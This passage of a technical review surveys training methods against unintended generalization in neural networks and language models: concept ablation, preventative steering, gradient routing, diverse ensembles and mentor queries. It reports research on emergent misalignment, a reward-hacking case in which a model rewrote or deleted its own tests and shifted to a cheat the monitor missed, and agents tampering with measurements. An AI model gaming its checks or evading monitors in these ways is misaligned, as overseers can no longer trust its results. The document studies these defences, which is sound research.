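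After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.75% of the model's responses to unrelated questions were coherent and misaligned. Removing the misalignment direction during training lowered this to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. The model still learned most of the narrow task, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% when a random direction was removed. Each condition had only one trained model.

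Writing insecure code is an odd stand-in for an intended task, and Riché and colleagues' tests are closer to what a designer would want. Their training data combine a harmless trait to learn with an unwanted one to avoid. In one test, the model had to learn to answer in French from examples that also gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average across nine such tests, CAFT balanced the two aims less well than preventative steering (explained below) or inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to misbehave during training and removes it afterwards. The margins of error were wide, and the researchers tuned some of the competing methods separately for each test.

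They also changed how CAFT finds its directions. They compared the original model with one trained to show only the unwanted trait, and took the five main directions at each of three layers. A language model then read the 20 passages that most activated each end of each direction and scored their relevance to the unwanted concept from 0 to 100. The method removed only directions that scored at least 70, and left a layer unchanged if none of its directions scored that high.

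### What the projection can miss

CAFT assumes that the unwanted concept has a direction, that the judge will recognise it, and that the model can't relearn the behaviour another way.

Good evidence supports the first assumption, but one concept may have several directions. Drake and Eberstadt took a finished model trained on bad medical advice and removed its own misalignment direction from a group of layers. Misaligned responses fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code did not have this effect. After correcting for the general similarity of all activations, they compared the directions for insecure code and for bad medical, financial and sports advice on a scale where 1 means identical. The closest pair scored 0.27, and the other five scored between 0.03 and 0.12. A designer therefore has to find the directions that a particular dataset strengthens.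 That may be fairly easy for narrow datasets, since Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on.

The second assumption limits the method to concepts that a judge can recognise from examples. If a direction responded to something nobody can name, like the signs of race in X-rays, the judge might see no pattern in its top examples and would probably leave it in place. The judging is also laborious. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the sparse-autoencoder approach requires a new autoencoder and human interpretation for every model. It adds that nobody has tested whether CAFT scales across the range of models the paper studies, which goes up to 671 billion parameters.

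The third assumption is the hardest to check. CAFT projects out directions at three layers, so a later layer could write the concept back. To prevent this, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to derailed responses at all 80 layers of a finished model. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, so some of the behaviour did not depend on that direction. A model in training has more ways to work around the projection, because its weights can adapt to it. CAFT therefore removes from the consistent set the rules that need the unwanted direction at the chosen layers, but leaves any that produce the same answers in other ways.

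A model that rarely gives bad answers to standard questions may still have the unwanted behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that several other common remedies, including inoculation prompting, can leave misalignment that reappears when a prompt contains the right trigger.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, from Anthropic's work on persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the formulas as

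v = average activation when told to be evil − average activation when told to be helpful

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The second formula applies only during training.

The method works by removing the need for the weights to learn the trait. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit with 3 extra units of malice. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to supply those 3 units. If the steering already supplies them, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the extra malice disappears when the steering stops. If the steering subtracts 3 units instead, the weights have to supply 6, which remain when the steering stops.

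Drake and Eberstadt observed this reverse effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Steering away from misalignment during training raised the rate of misaligned responses from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was between 15.5% and 19.4%. They conclude that removing a direction is not a general remedy. But their result is only indirect evidence that CAFT would backfire on the same data, because steering subtracts a fixed amount, which creates pressure to compensate, while CAFT uses a projection, which blocks the training signal in that direction.

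Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets of subtly harmful answers. The table gives the share of misaligned responses to general questions and to questions like those in the training data.

| Training data | General, ordinary | General, steered | Similar questions, ordinary | Similar questions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
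| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

With steering, emergent misalignment fell by about 97% on average, but on three of the four datasets the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour. That matters little if the narrow behaviour is harmful. In supervised training, steering interfered less with learning harmless tasks. For example, accuracy on questions in Faroese was 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without.

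In reinforcement learning, however, steering prevented a smaller model from improving at maths problems. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but accuracy was 66.0% after training with weak steering and 38.3% with strong steering. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, which the added vector distorts.

### Confining a concept to removable parts

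CAFT and preventative steering both need a direction for the unwanted concept. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that needs only some labelled examples. For each example, the designers choose which parts of the network may learn from it, and multiply the training signal to the other parts by zero or a small number. The network still computes its outputs in the usual way. If all the labelled examples of an unwanted ability train one region, the designers can delete that region afterwards.

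Cloud and colleagues tried to remove virology from a language model of 0.7 billion parameters. They sent the training signal for 20 tokens (words and word fragments such as "virus" and "vaccine") to a small region of the model, then deleted that region. The deletion damaged the whole model, so they trained it briefly on general text to repair it. Even after they retrained it on two virology documents, its loss on virology text was 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the loss calculation hardly changed the result, so the region had apparently learned about virology more broadly.

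Once a region of the model has learned a feature from labelled examples, it also helps the model predict related unlabelled ones, which reduces the pressure to learn the feature elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, gradient routing removed knowledge about forests better than discarding the labelled stories did, as long as some forest stories were unlabelled. However, gradient routing also worsened the model's performance on the other stories.

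Their experiment with an agent is closer to the problem of unintended goals. The agent moved around a grid containing a diamond, which it was supposed to reach, and a ghost, which it was not. The reward distinguished between the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. Ordinary training rewarded it for reaching either one when there was no oversight, and it learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and seek nearby ones otherwise. With gradient routing, the researchers used episodes with known outcomes to train separate "diamond" and "ghost" modules, then kept only the diamond module. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much.

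Later versions have scaled up the removal of knowledge:

- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. It took 92 million tokens of further training to recover the knowledge, compared with 13 million after a standard method of removing knowledge from finished models. Training on general knowledge was 6% less efficient.
- Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not used the method in any production model.
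- *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", the specialised subnetworks that many large models already contain.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve number puzzles by writing code. The model also had to return the test for its code, and got full reward if the code passed, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor caught only the crudest cheat, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised that cheat, the model stopped using it and learned to delete part of the test instead, which it did on about 26% of attempts. Training against a readout of a model's internal activity could likewise make the readout less reliable, because the training can favour versions of the model that keep the unwanted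 concept in a form the readout doesn't detect.

Ward and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to route learning from each attempt to a particular part of the network. Flagged attempts trained a removable component. Before the researchers deleted this component, the model used the crude cheat on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and when cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than it had before training. When they deleted the same component from a model trained without routing, the cheating rate was still about 22%. Preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles.

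The method also relied on a second set of coding problems, where the model could not cheat, to train the part of the network that would remain. Training on those problems alone improved puzzle solving only slightly, so most of the gain came from the puzzles with the faulty reward.

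## Ensembles that keep several hypotheses

The methods described so far require someone to know in advance which features the learner should or shouldn't use. When nobody knows this, designers can train an ensemble whose members all fit the labelled data but give different answers on new inputs, and choose among them later.

The members of a useful ensemble need some pressure to differ, because training the same network several times can produce networks that all rely on the same feature. On the harder version of Waterbirds, where the background always matches the bird in training, Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy of only 34.8%. Both networks had the same inductive bias, so both learned to classify birds by the background.

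### Retraining for another explanation

Ross and colleagues applied this kind of pressure in 2017, in the version of their gradient penalty that needs no human marks:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Mark the parts of each training input where the gradient is at least 67% as large as its largest value. This usually covers 2% to 5% of the parts.
3. Train another network with a penalty on its gradient at the marked parts.
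4. Add the parts that this network relied on to the marks, and repeat until accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing.

In the toy task with 5-by-5 images, the first network used the four corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither and did no better than guessing, which suggests that the procedure had found every accurate rule. On Decoy MNIST, the second network was already as accurate as one trained on digits without the grey squares, but by the last round some networks were using the squares again.

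Like other gradient penalties, this method works poorly when features occupy the same pixels, so later methods compare the models' predictions instead of their gradients. On the Waterbirds task above, Lee and colleagues found that an ensemble whose members had to have different gradients scored 33.4%, while their own method, which compares predictions, scored 82.4%.

### Independent answers and opposite answers

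Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It trains a single network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. Besides the labelled data, it needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. The loss is

Σᵢ error(hᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(hᵢ; hⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(hᵢ, y)

The first term is the error of each head hᵢ on the labelled data. In the second term, I(hᵢ; hⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which is zero if knowing one head's answers doesn't help predict the other's. A head could make this zero by giving every unlabelled image the same label, so the third term penalises any difference D between the mix of a head's answers and the expected mix of labels.

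Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which pushes the models to give opposite answers. It trains a first model h₁ in the ordinary way and then a second one, h₂, to minimise

error(h₂) + α · average of −log[ p₁(yes) · p₂(no) + p₁(no) · p₂(yes) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, and the average is over the unlabelled inputs. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If both are 90% sure of the same answer, the penalty is 1.71. If they are 90% sure of opposite answers, it is 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues train the models one after another because training them together was unstable.

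D-BAT provably finds the second feature in a simple case. Suppose colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and the first model uses only colour. If the unlabelled data contain inputs where colour and shape conflict, the best second model uses only shape.

Lee and colleagues avoided requiring models to give opposite answers, because a model that reverses another model's answer on every new input still relies on the same features.

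### Disagreeing only where the heads already differ

The third algorithm is ACE, the "algorithm for concept extrapolation", which Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Two heads that start from different random numbers will differ slightly on some new inputs, and ACE enlarges these differences. For each batch of unlabelled inputs, it does the following:

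1. Calculate the probability that head 1 says "no" and head 2 says "yes" for each input, and the probability of the reverse.
2. Select the k inputs most likely to divide the heads in the first way, and the k most likely to divide them in the second.
3. Train the heads towards those opposite answers, as if they were correct labels.

The loss for two heads is

error(h₁) + error(h₂) + average over T₀₁ of [ℓ(h₁, no) + ℓ(h₂, yes)] + average over T₁₀ of [ℓ(h₁, yes) + ℓ(h₂, no)]

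where T₀₁ and T₁₀ are the two selected groups and ℓ is the usual loss for a given answer. Inputs outside these groups add nothing, so the heads are free to agree on them. The designer sets k by choosing a lower bound on the disagreement rate, and training raises the bound gradually from zero.

Training the heads towards definite answers also makes them confident, which tends to move their decision boundaries into gaps between clusters of inputs. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie in these gaps.

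### A hundred unlabelled images

Suppose the unlabelled data are 100 photographs: 45 waterbirds on water, 45 landbirds on land, five waterbirds on land and five landbirds on water. Ideally, one head would learn to classify the photographs by the bird and the other by the background. They would then disagree on the ten photographs where the bird and background don't match.

DivDis penalizes this ideal pair because their answers are far from independent, since the background usually predicts the bird. If both classes are equally common, independent heads would produce each of the four combinations of answers 25 times and so disagree on 50 photographs. At least 40 of those disagreements would be wrong, because the bird and the background match in those photographs.

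D-BAT's loss is lowest when the two heads disagree on all 100 photographs, even though bird and background conflict in only ten. If the first head relied on the background, the second would then identify the bird correctly only in those ten.

With a lower bound of 10%, ACE selects five photographs in each direction. The ideal pair already disagrees on ten, so its penalty is zero.

| Method | Disagreements at the lowest loss | False disagreements |
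|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 50 | At least 40 |
| D-BAT | 100 | 90 |
| ACE, lower bound of 4% | 4 or more | None required |
| ACE, lower bound of 10% | 10 or more | None required |
| ACE, lower bound of 20% | 20 or more | At least 10 |

Daniels and colleagues prove that, in general, the ideal pair minimises D-BAT's penalty only if the true disagreement rate is 100%, and minimises DivDis's penalty only at one particular rate. That rate is 50% for balanced classes and 18% if each concept applies to a tenth of the inputs. ACE's penalty works at any rate at or above the lower bound.

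In practice, DivDis and D-BAT need not produce this many false disagreements, because the heads also have to fit the labelled data and designers can give the disagreement term a small weight. ACE's guarantee is also fairly weak. With a bound of 4%, any two heads that confidently disagree on two photographs in each direction incur no penalty, whatever they disagree about. A low bound is safe but does little to make the heads separate fully.

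### Results on images and text

Daniels and colleagues tested the three algorithms on six datasets where two concepts match perfectly in training. One was a toy problem, four used images and one used pairs of sentences, where negation words such as "not" always coincided with a contradiction. They varied the disagreement rate in the unlabelled data from 10% to 100% in five steps, and measured how accurately the two heads learned both concepts.

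The results mostly matched the theory. DivDis did best at a rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and both did worse at other rates. ACE with a bound of 10% beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but became less accurate as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, ACE did best at rates of 50% or more and poorly at lower rates.

They also used the ordinary version of Waterbirds. The table shows how accurately the better head recognised birds and the other head recognised backgrounds.

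| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Backgrounds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. The difference in background accuracy is much clearer, which suggests that ACE separated the two concepts better. But the researchers used labelled test data to decide which head was which, so these figures measure how well the best head did without testing whether a designer would have picked it. The ensembles also had unlabelled images from the test conditions, which ordinary training does not use.

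Tuning affects these comparisons considerably. Lee and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% for DivDis on Waterbirds when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, and 81.0% when they chose them by average accuracy. Daniels and colleagues, who chose settings without labels from the new conditions, got 67.7%. For D-BAT, Pagliardini and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.7%, while Daniels and colleagues got 60.2%.

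DivDis does not always outperform methods that train a single model. On a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a method that gives extra weight to misclassified examples reached 81.1%. But that method needed group labels to do this well, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6% when Lee and colleagues tuned it by average accuracy.

### Disagreement over the wrong features

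A disagreement penalty doesn't specify what the models should disagree about. Daniels and colleagues note that heads can learn to disagree over unrelated features as long as they still fit the labelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a related failure that occurs when telling the unlabelled inputs from the training inputs is easier than learning a second feature.

For example, suppose the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera. The second model could classify photographs from the old camera by their background and reverse that rule for the new one. It would fit all the labels and disagree with the first model on every new photograph, but it would have learned nothing about birds. Its only new feature would be the type of camera, which nobody would endorse as a reason for the answer.

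### A few heads and thousands of rules

In the four-feature example, the 4,096 rules that fit the training data differ in how they label 12 open inputs. Benoit and colleagues prove that a modest number of very different rules need not include one close to the truth. For 12 inputs, their result allows a set of 23 rules in which any two agree on at most half of the inputs and no rule gets more than half of them right.

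Diversity therefore has to be combined with an inductive bias that favours sensible rules. Lee and colleagues found that 20 heads covered the whole range of boundaries that fit the data in a toy problem where the heads could learn only straight lines. A large neural network can represent far more rules, and adding heads does not seem to help much. Benoit and colleagues raised the number of hypotheses from two to five for networks that had not done best on their tasks. On Waterbirds with a perfectly matching background, the best D-BAT model stayed at 57.1%, and the best DivDis head varied between 48.4% and 51.7%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads.

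These ensembles also contain only rules that fit the training data about equally well. If a spurious feature helps predict the training labels, as surgeons' ink marks may for skin lesions, a rule that ignores the feature will fit slightly worse, and training may not keep any head that uses that rule.

### Sensitivity to the unlabelled data and the network

The unlabelled data is these methods' only source of information about the new conditions. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT both with unlabelled data that resembled the test data and with unlabelled data from elsewhere. Two of their tasks paired an image of a digit with one of a piece of clothing or a vehicle. The digit predicted the label perfectly in training but was random in the test. The third task was to find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital.

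| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, data like the test | D-BAT, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the vehicle task, the other data showed animals and other objects but no cars or trucks. D-BAT still beat the 50% expected from guessing, but its advantage shrank by nearly two thirds.

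Even the right kind of data may have the wrong disagreement rate. Benoit and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the rate moved away from the one that suited each method. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the rate by running ACE with many bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out data. This worked well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they knew the true rates when they chose the cut-off for a noticeable rise.

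The type of network matters about as much. Benoit and colleagues tried several designs and kinds of pretraining, and found that switching from the best to the second best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points. The best choice differed between datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict it.

It can also depend on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues used two spurious rules that matched the labels perfectly in training. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one, and a ResNet18 the other. They then trained both types of network with D-BAT on two unlabelled batches. In each batch, one of the spurious rules was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

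| Rule that is always wrong in the batch | Simple network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The simple network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's second model predicts the opposite of the first, so it does well only if the first model's rule is wrong throughout the batch. To collect such a batch, a designer would have to know which spurious rule a network will learn, and the ensemble was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

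If new data are hard to collect, a generative model may be able to supply them. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on pictures in which features such as colour and shape always went together. The generators still produced new combinations of these features, and ensembles trained to disagree on the generated images became nearly as diverse as ensembles that used real images.

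### Scaling up to ImageNet and language models

Most of these experiments involve two classes and two known concepts. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues applied the approach to ImageNet's 1,000 classes in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024). Their method encourages the models to disagree on training images that are difficult for the ensemble, without using any unlabelled data. It compares only one random pair of models at each step.

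The table shows the accuracy of the ensembles' averaged answers. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks misclassified, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions.

| Models | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| 5, ordinary training with varied settings | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| 5, D-BAT | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% |
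| 5, new method | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| 50, ordinary training with varied settings | 85.5% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| 50, new method | 83.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% |

The new method did best on the two unusual test sets. With 50 models, it lost almost two points on ordinary images. This may be because the images used for disagreement have known labels, so whenever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

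The improvement comes mainly from averaging. When Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best of five models for each test set, the new method scored 38.3% on ImageNet-A and 45.3% on ImageNet-R, while ordinary training with varied settings scored 38.5% and 45.4%. Averaging many different models may make answers more reliable, but on these tests the new method would not have helped a designer who wants one model that follows an endorsed rule.

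Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also retrained networks repeatedly, but blocked directions inside the network instead of parts of the input. After each round, he found the three most important input directions of every weight matrix and projected them out so that later networks couldn't use them. The projection is like the one in concept ablation fine-tuning, except that nobody judges whether the directions are unwanted.

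He tested this on pairs of images showing a digit and a vehicle, both of which predicted the label perfectly. In the first rounds, swapping the digit for the other digit reversed nearly every answer, while swapping the vehicle had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle produced errors on more than 70% of images. The networks learned to use the vehicle without unlabelled data or human marks, but they also made more errors on ordinary held-out images.

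The method worked less well in larger image networks. Yunis measured how useful the features of ten networks were for a related task on new data. Accuracy was 30.4% with blocking and 29.8% for ten networks trained from different random starts. The blocked networks resembled one another about as much as the ordinary ones did, so they had probably learned the same features in a different arrangement. Directly penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations clearly improved results on images.

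In language models, however, ensembles trained with this penalty, or with any of three other methods for making the members differ, were no better than ordinary ensembles at predicting text unlike the training data. Yunis concludes that language has plenty of varied features to learn, but that ordinary optimisation makes it hard to exploit them. Other diversity losses may do better, but these results don't support using the approach on the systems where unintended goals would matter most.

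### Costs in accuracy and computation

An ensemble can keep several hypotheses with little loss of accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, and accuracy was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92% with ordinary training. But stronger pressure to differ can reduce accuracy substantially. Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 networks on coloured shapes and on photographs of faces, with several features that each predicted the label perfectly. With ordinary training, every network relied mainly on colour for the shapes and ethnicity for the faces. The table compares ordinary training with two penalties that encourage disagreement on real images: an adaptation of DivDis, and one that maximises the distance between the networks' predicted probabilities (KL divergence).

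| Task and penalty | Networks relying mainly on another feature | Average accuracy on familiar data |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, none | 0% | 100% |
| Shapes, DivDis | 9% | 74.4% |
| Shapes, KL divergence | 32% | 58.3% |
| Faces, none | 0% | 93.1% |
| Faces, DivDis | 8% | 90.3% |
| Faces, KL divergence | 41% | 60.4% |

Guessing would score 50% on the faces, so many of the networks in the last row may have learned very little. The researchers assigned each network to the feature it followed most accurately, even if it followed none well, so some of the apparent diversity may just be poor performance.

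An ensemble member that ignores a predictive feature loses the same information as a model barred from using it, but an ensemble lets designers compare the models' accuracy before choosing one.

DivDis takes about twice as much computation per training step as ordinary training, because it processes a batch of unlabelled inputs alongside each labelled one. Its heads share most of the network, so adding a head takes little extra computation. D-BAT and the retraining methods need a full training run for every hypothesis. Comparing every pair of models also takes much more computation in large ensembles, since five models form 10 pairs and 50 models form 1,225. Rubinstein and colleagues avoided this by comparing one pair at a time and training only the last two layers of each model, which let them run each ImageNet experiment in 2 to 12 hours on consumer graphics cards.

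## Choosing among the hypotheses that remain

An ensemble gives designers several models that fit the training data, but they can't choose among them using that data alone. To choose, they can label a few inputs on which the models disagree, inspect what each model responds to, or have the system ask a supervisor. Until they have chosen, the system can take only actions that are acceptable under every remaining model.

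### How many answers it takes

A yes/no answer can at best halve a set of hypotheses, so telling N of them apart takes at least log₂ N answers in the worst case. In the four-feature example, 4,096 rules fit the training data, so the learner needs 12 answers. Only 12 inputs are outside the training data, and the rules include every combination of labels for them, so the learner can't infer one input's label from the others and has to ask about all 12.

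If designers forbid C, 16 rules remain, and four answers are enough to identify the right one. If they allow only "follow A", "follow B" and "follow C", two answers are always enough. The first question can be an input where only A is "yes". If its label is "yes", the rule is "follow A", and if its label is "no", one more question separates "follow B" from "follow C".

| Rules allowed | Number that fit | Answers needed at most | Inputs on which all of them agree |
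|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4,096 | 12 | 4 of 16 |
| Any that ignore C | 16 | 4 | 8 of 16 |
| "Follow A", "follow B", "follow C" | 3 | 2 | 4 of 16 |

Restricting the learner saves more questions as the number of features grows. Suppose there are ten yes/no features, of which three match the label in training and seven vary freely. Training then covers 256 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and an unrestricted learner needs 768 more answers. Forbidding one of the three predictive features reduces this to 256. A learner that can only follow one of the three still needs at most two answers, which makes questioning practical.

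The restriction can also exclude the right rule. Suppose the right rule, which fits the training data, is to answer "yes" only when both A and B are "yes". If the learner asks about an input where only A is "yes", the answer is "no", which eliminates "follow A". Asking about an input where only B is "yes" eliminates "follow B" in the same way. After these two correct answers, the learner is left with "follow C", which is wrong. A third question, about an input where only C is "yes", would reveal the mistake, so asking a few more questions than the minimum is worthwhile.

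### Labels and attribution maps

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose among the heads of a DivDis ensemble. The most efficient is to sort the unlabelled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, have someone label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. They normally used 16 labels, though one was sometimes enough. On tasks where the spurious feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that fine-tuned a model on 128 labels.

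Labelling a random sample is simpler, because people can do it before training the ensemble, but it wastes labels. If two heads disagree on 10% of inputs, people must label 29 random inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one that distinguishes them.

The other option requires no new labels. A person looks at a map of the image regions that matter to each head and picks the head that uses the right region. A program could make this comparison using existing outlines of the objects. Like other methods based on location, this one can't distinguish a digit's shape from its colour.

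### One question about a coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used ACE to choose between goals for an agent. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They then had it explore, without rewards, 50 levels with the coin in random places. The agent moved mostly right, and they recorded its first 50 steps in each level.

From these recordings, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person can choose between them with a single yes/no answer after comparing a high-scoring image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

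| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The coin is often on the way, so even random moves to the right collect it in more than half the levels. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which suggests it was pursuing the coin, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not train an agent on the true reward in these levels, so it is unclear how many misses came from lack of skill. The ACE agent also had extra practice on the new levels, which may account for some of its lead over the standard agent. The algorithm was proprietary, and the paper doesn't describe it in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment.

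One answer was enough because ACE had already reduced the possible reward functions to two, and because the images made the difference obvious.

### Acting without an answer

The agent in the third row, which the researchers call prudent, maximises the average of the two reward functions. It needs no human answer, and its gain was about 60% of that achieved by the agent that received one.

Averaging is not always cautious, though. Suppose one action scores 1 under the first goal and −0.4 under the second, while another scores 0.2 under both. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, so an averaging agent takes the first action, which would do harm if the second goal is right. An agent that compares each action's worst score takes the second action.

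A stricter policy is to act only when every hypothesis recommends the same action. In the four-feature example, a learner with all 4,096 rules could act only on the four inputs it saw in training. Forbidding C would let it act on eight.

### An agent that asks too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help while it played. The agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The mentor, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins, supplied the next action whenever the first agent asked.

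The researchers first had the agent ask when it was unsure what to do, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. All five measures of uncertainty they tried helped the agent get the coin more often, even when it asked rarely, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall on the right, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

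They then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to place representations of the training images inside the smallest possible sphere and scores new images by their distance from the centre. It worked better on the agent's internal activity than on the raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. Even so, it did only about as well as asking at random moments, which clearly beat all five measures of uncertainty. Random questions probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

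To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The policy given the raw images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the first agent's internal activity asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges, where coins were common. This suggests that the agent's internal activity doesn't represent the coin at all, though the evidence is indirect because asking near ledges may have worked well enough.

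An agent that has learned only "go right" has no reason to be unsure when it sees a coin, because the coin doesn't affect what it should do next. Its uncertainty is about how to reach a goal, when it should be about which goal to pursue. An ensemble that included both "go right" and "get the coin" could detect the difference when its members disagreed, but Trinh and colleagues did not test one. Their agent also didn't learn from the mentor's actions, so asking for help never ruled out the wrong goal.

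The difficulty also appears outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policies. The designers could not practise with the expert during training, so they simulated the situation with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. This was a good way to choose among candidate policies, and Danesh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the policies.

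### When the task shows which head to trust

Daniels and colleagues found a case where designers could choose a head without new labels. The task was to detect measurement tampering, where an AI agent makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the measurements. In one dataset, the outcome is whether a diamond is still in its vault.

The training data came from situations where the measurements were accurate, so "the diamond is safe" and "the measurements show the diamond is safe" were always both true or both false. The unlabelled data included tampering, and about 10% of its apparently good outcomes were fake. The agent never tampered when the diamond was safe, so the two concepts could differ only when the measurements looked good but the outcome was bad. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained the ACE heads to disagree only in that direction. The head that outputs "no" whenever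 the two disagree tracks the diamond.

They tested ACE and DivDis on this dataset and on a dataset of generated stories, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured the AUC for telling real good outcomes from fake ones. An existing method that looks for evidence of tampering did best, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. ACE and DivDis both beat the other existing methods, and ACE beat DivDis, especially on the stories.

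ACE and DivDis did not use the several measurements available in each case, so they may be more useful against an agent that never leaves traces of a failed attempt. But choosing the right head depends on the designers being right about how the heads disagree. If the agent also tampered when the diamond was safe, or if the heads disagreed about something else, the "no" head might not be the right one.

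### When occasional questions can prevent a catastrophe

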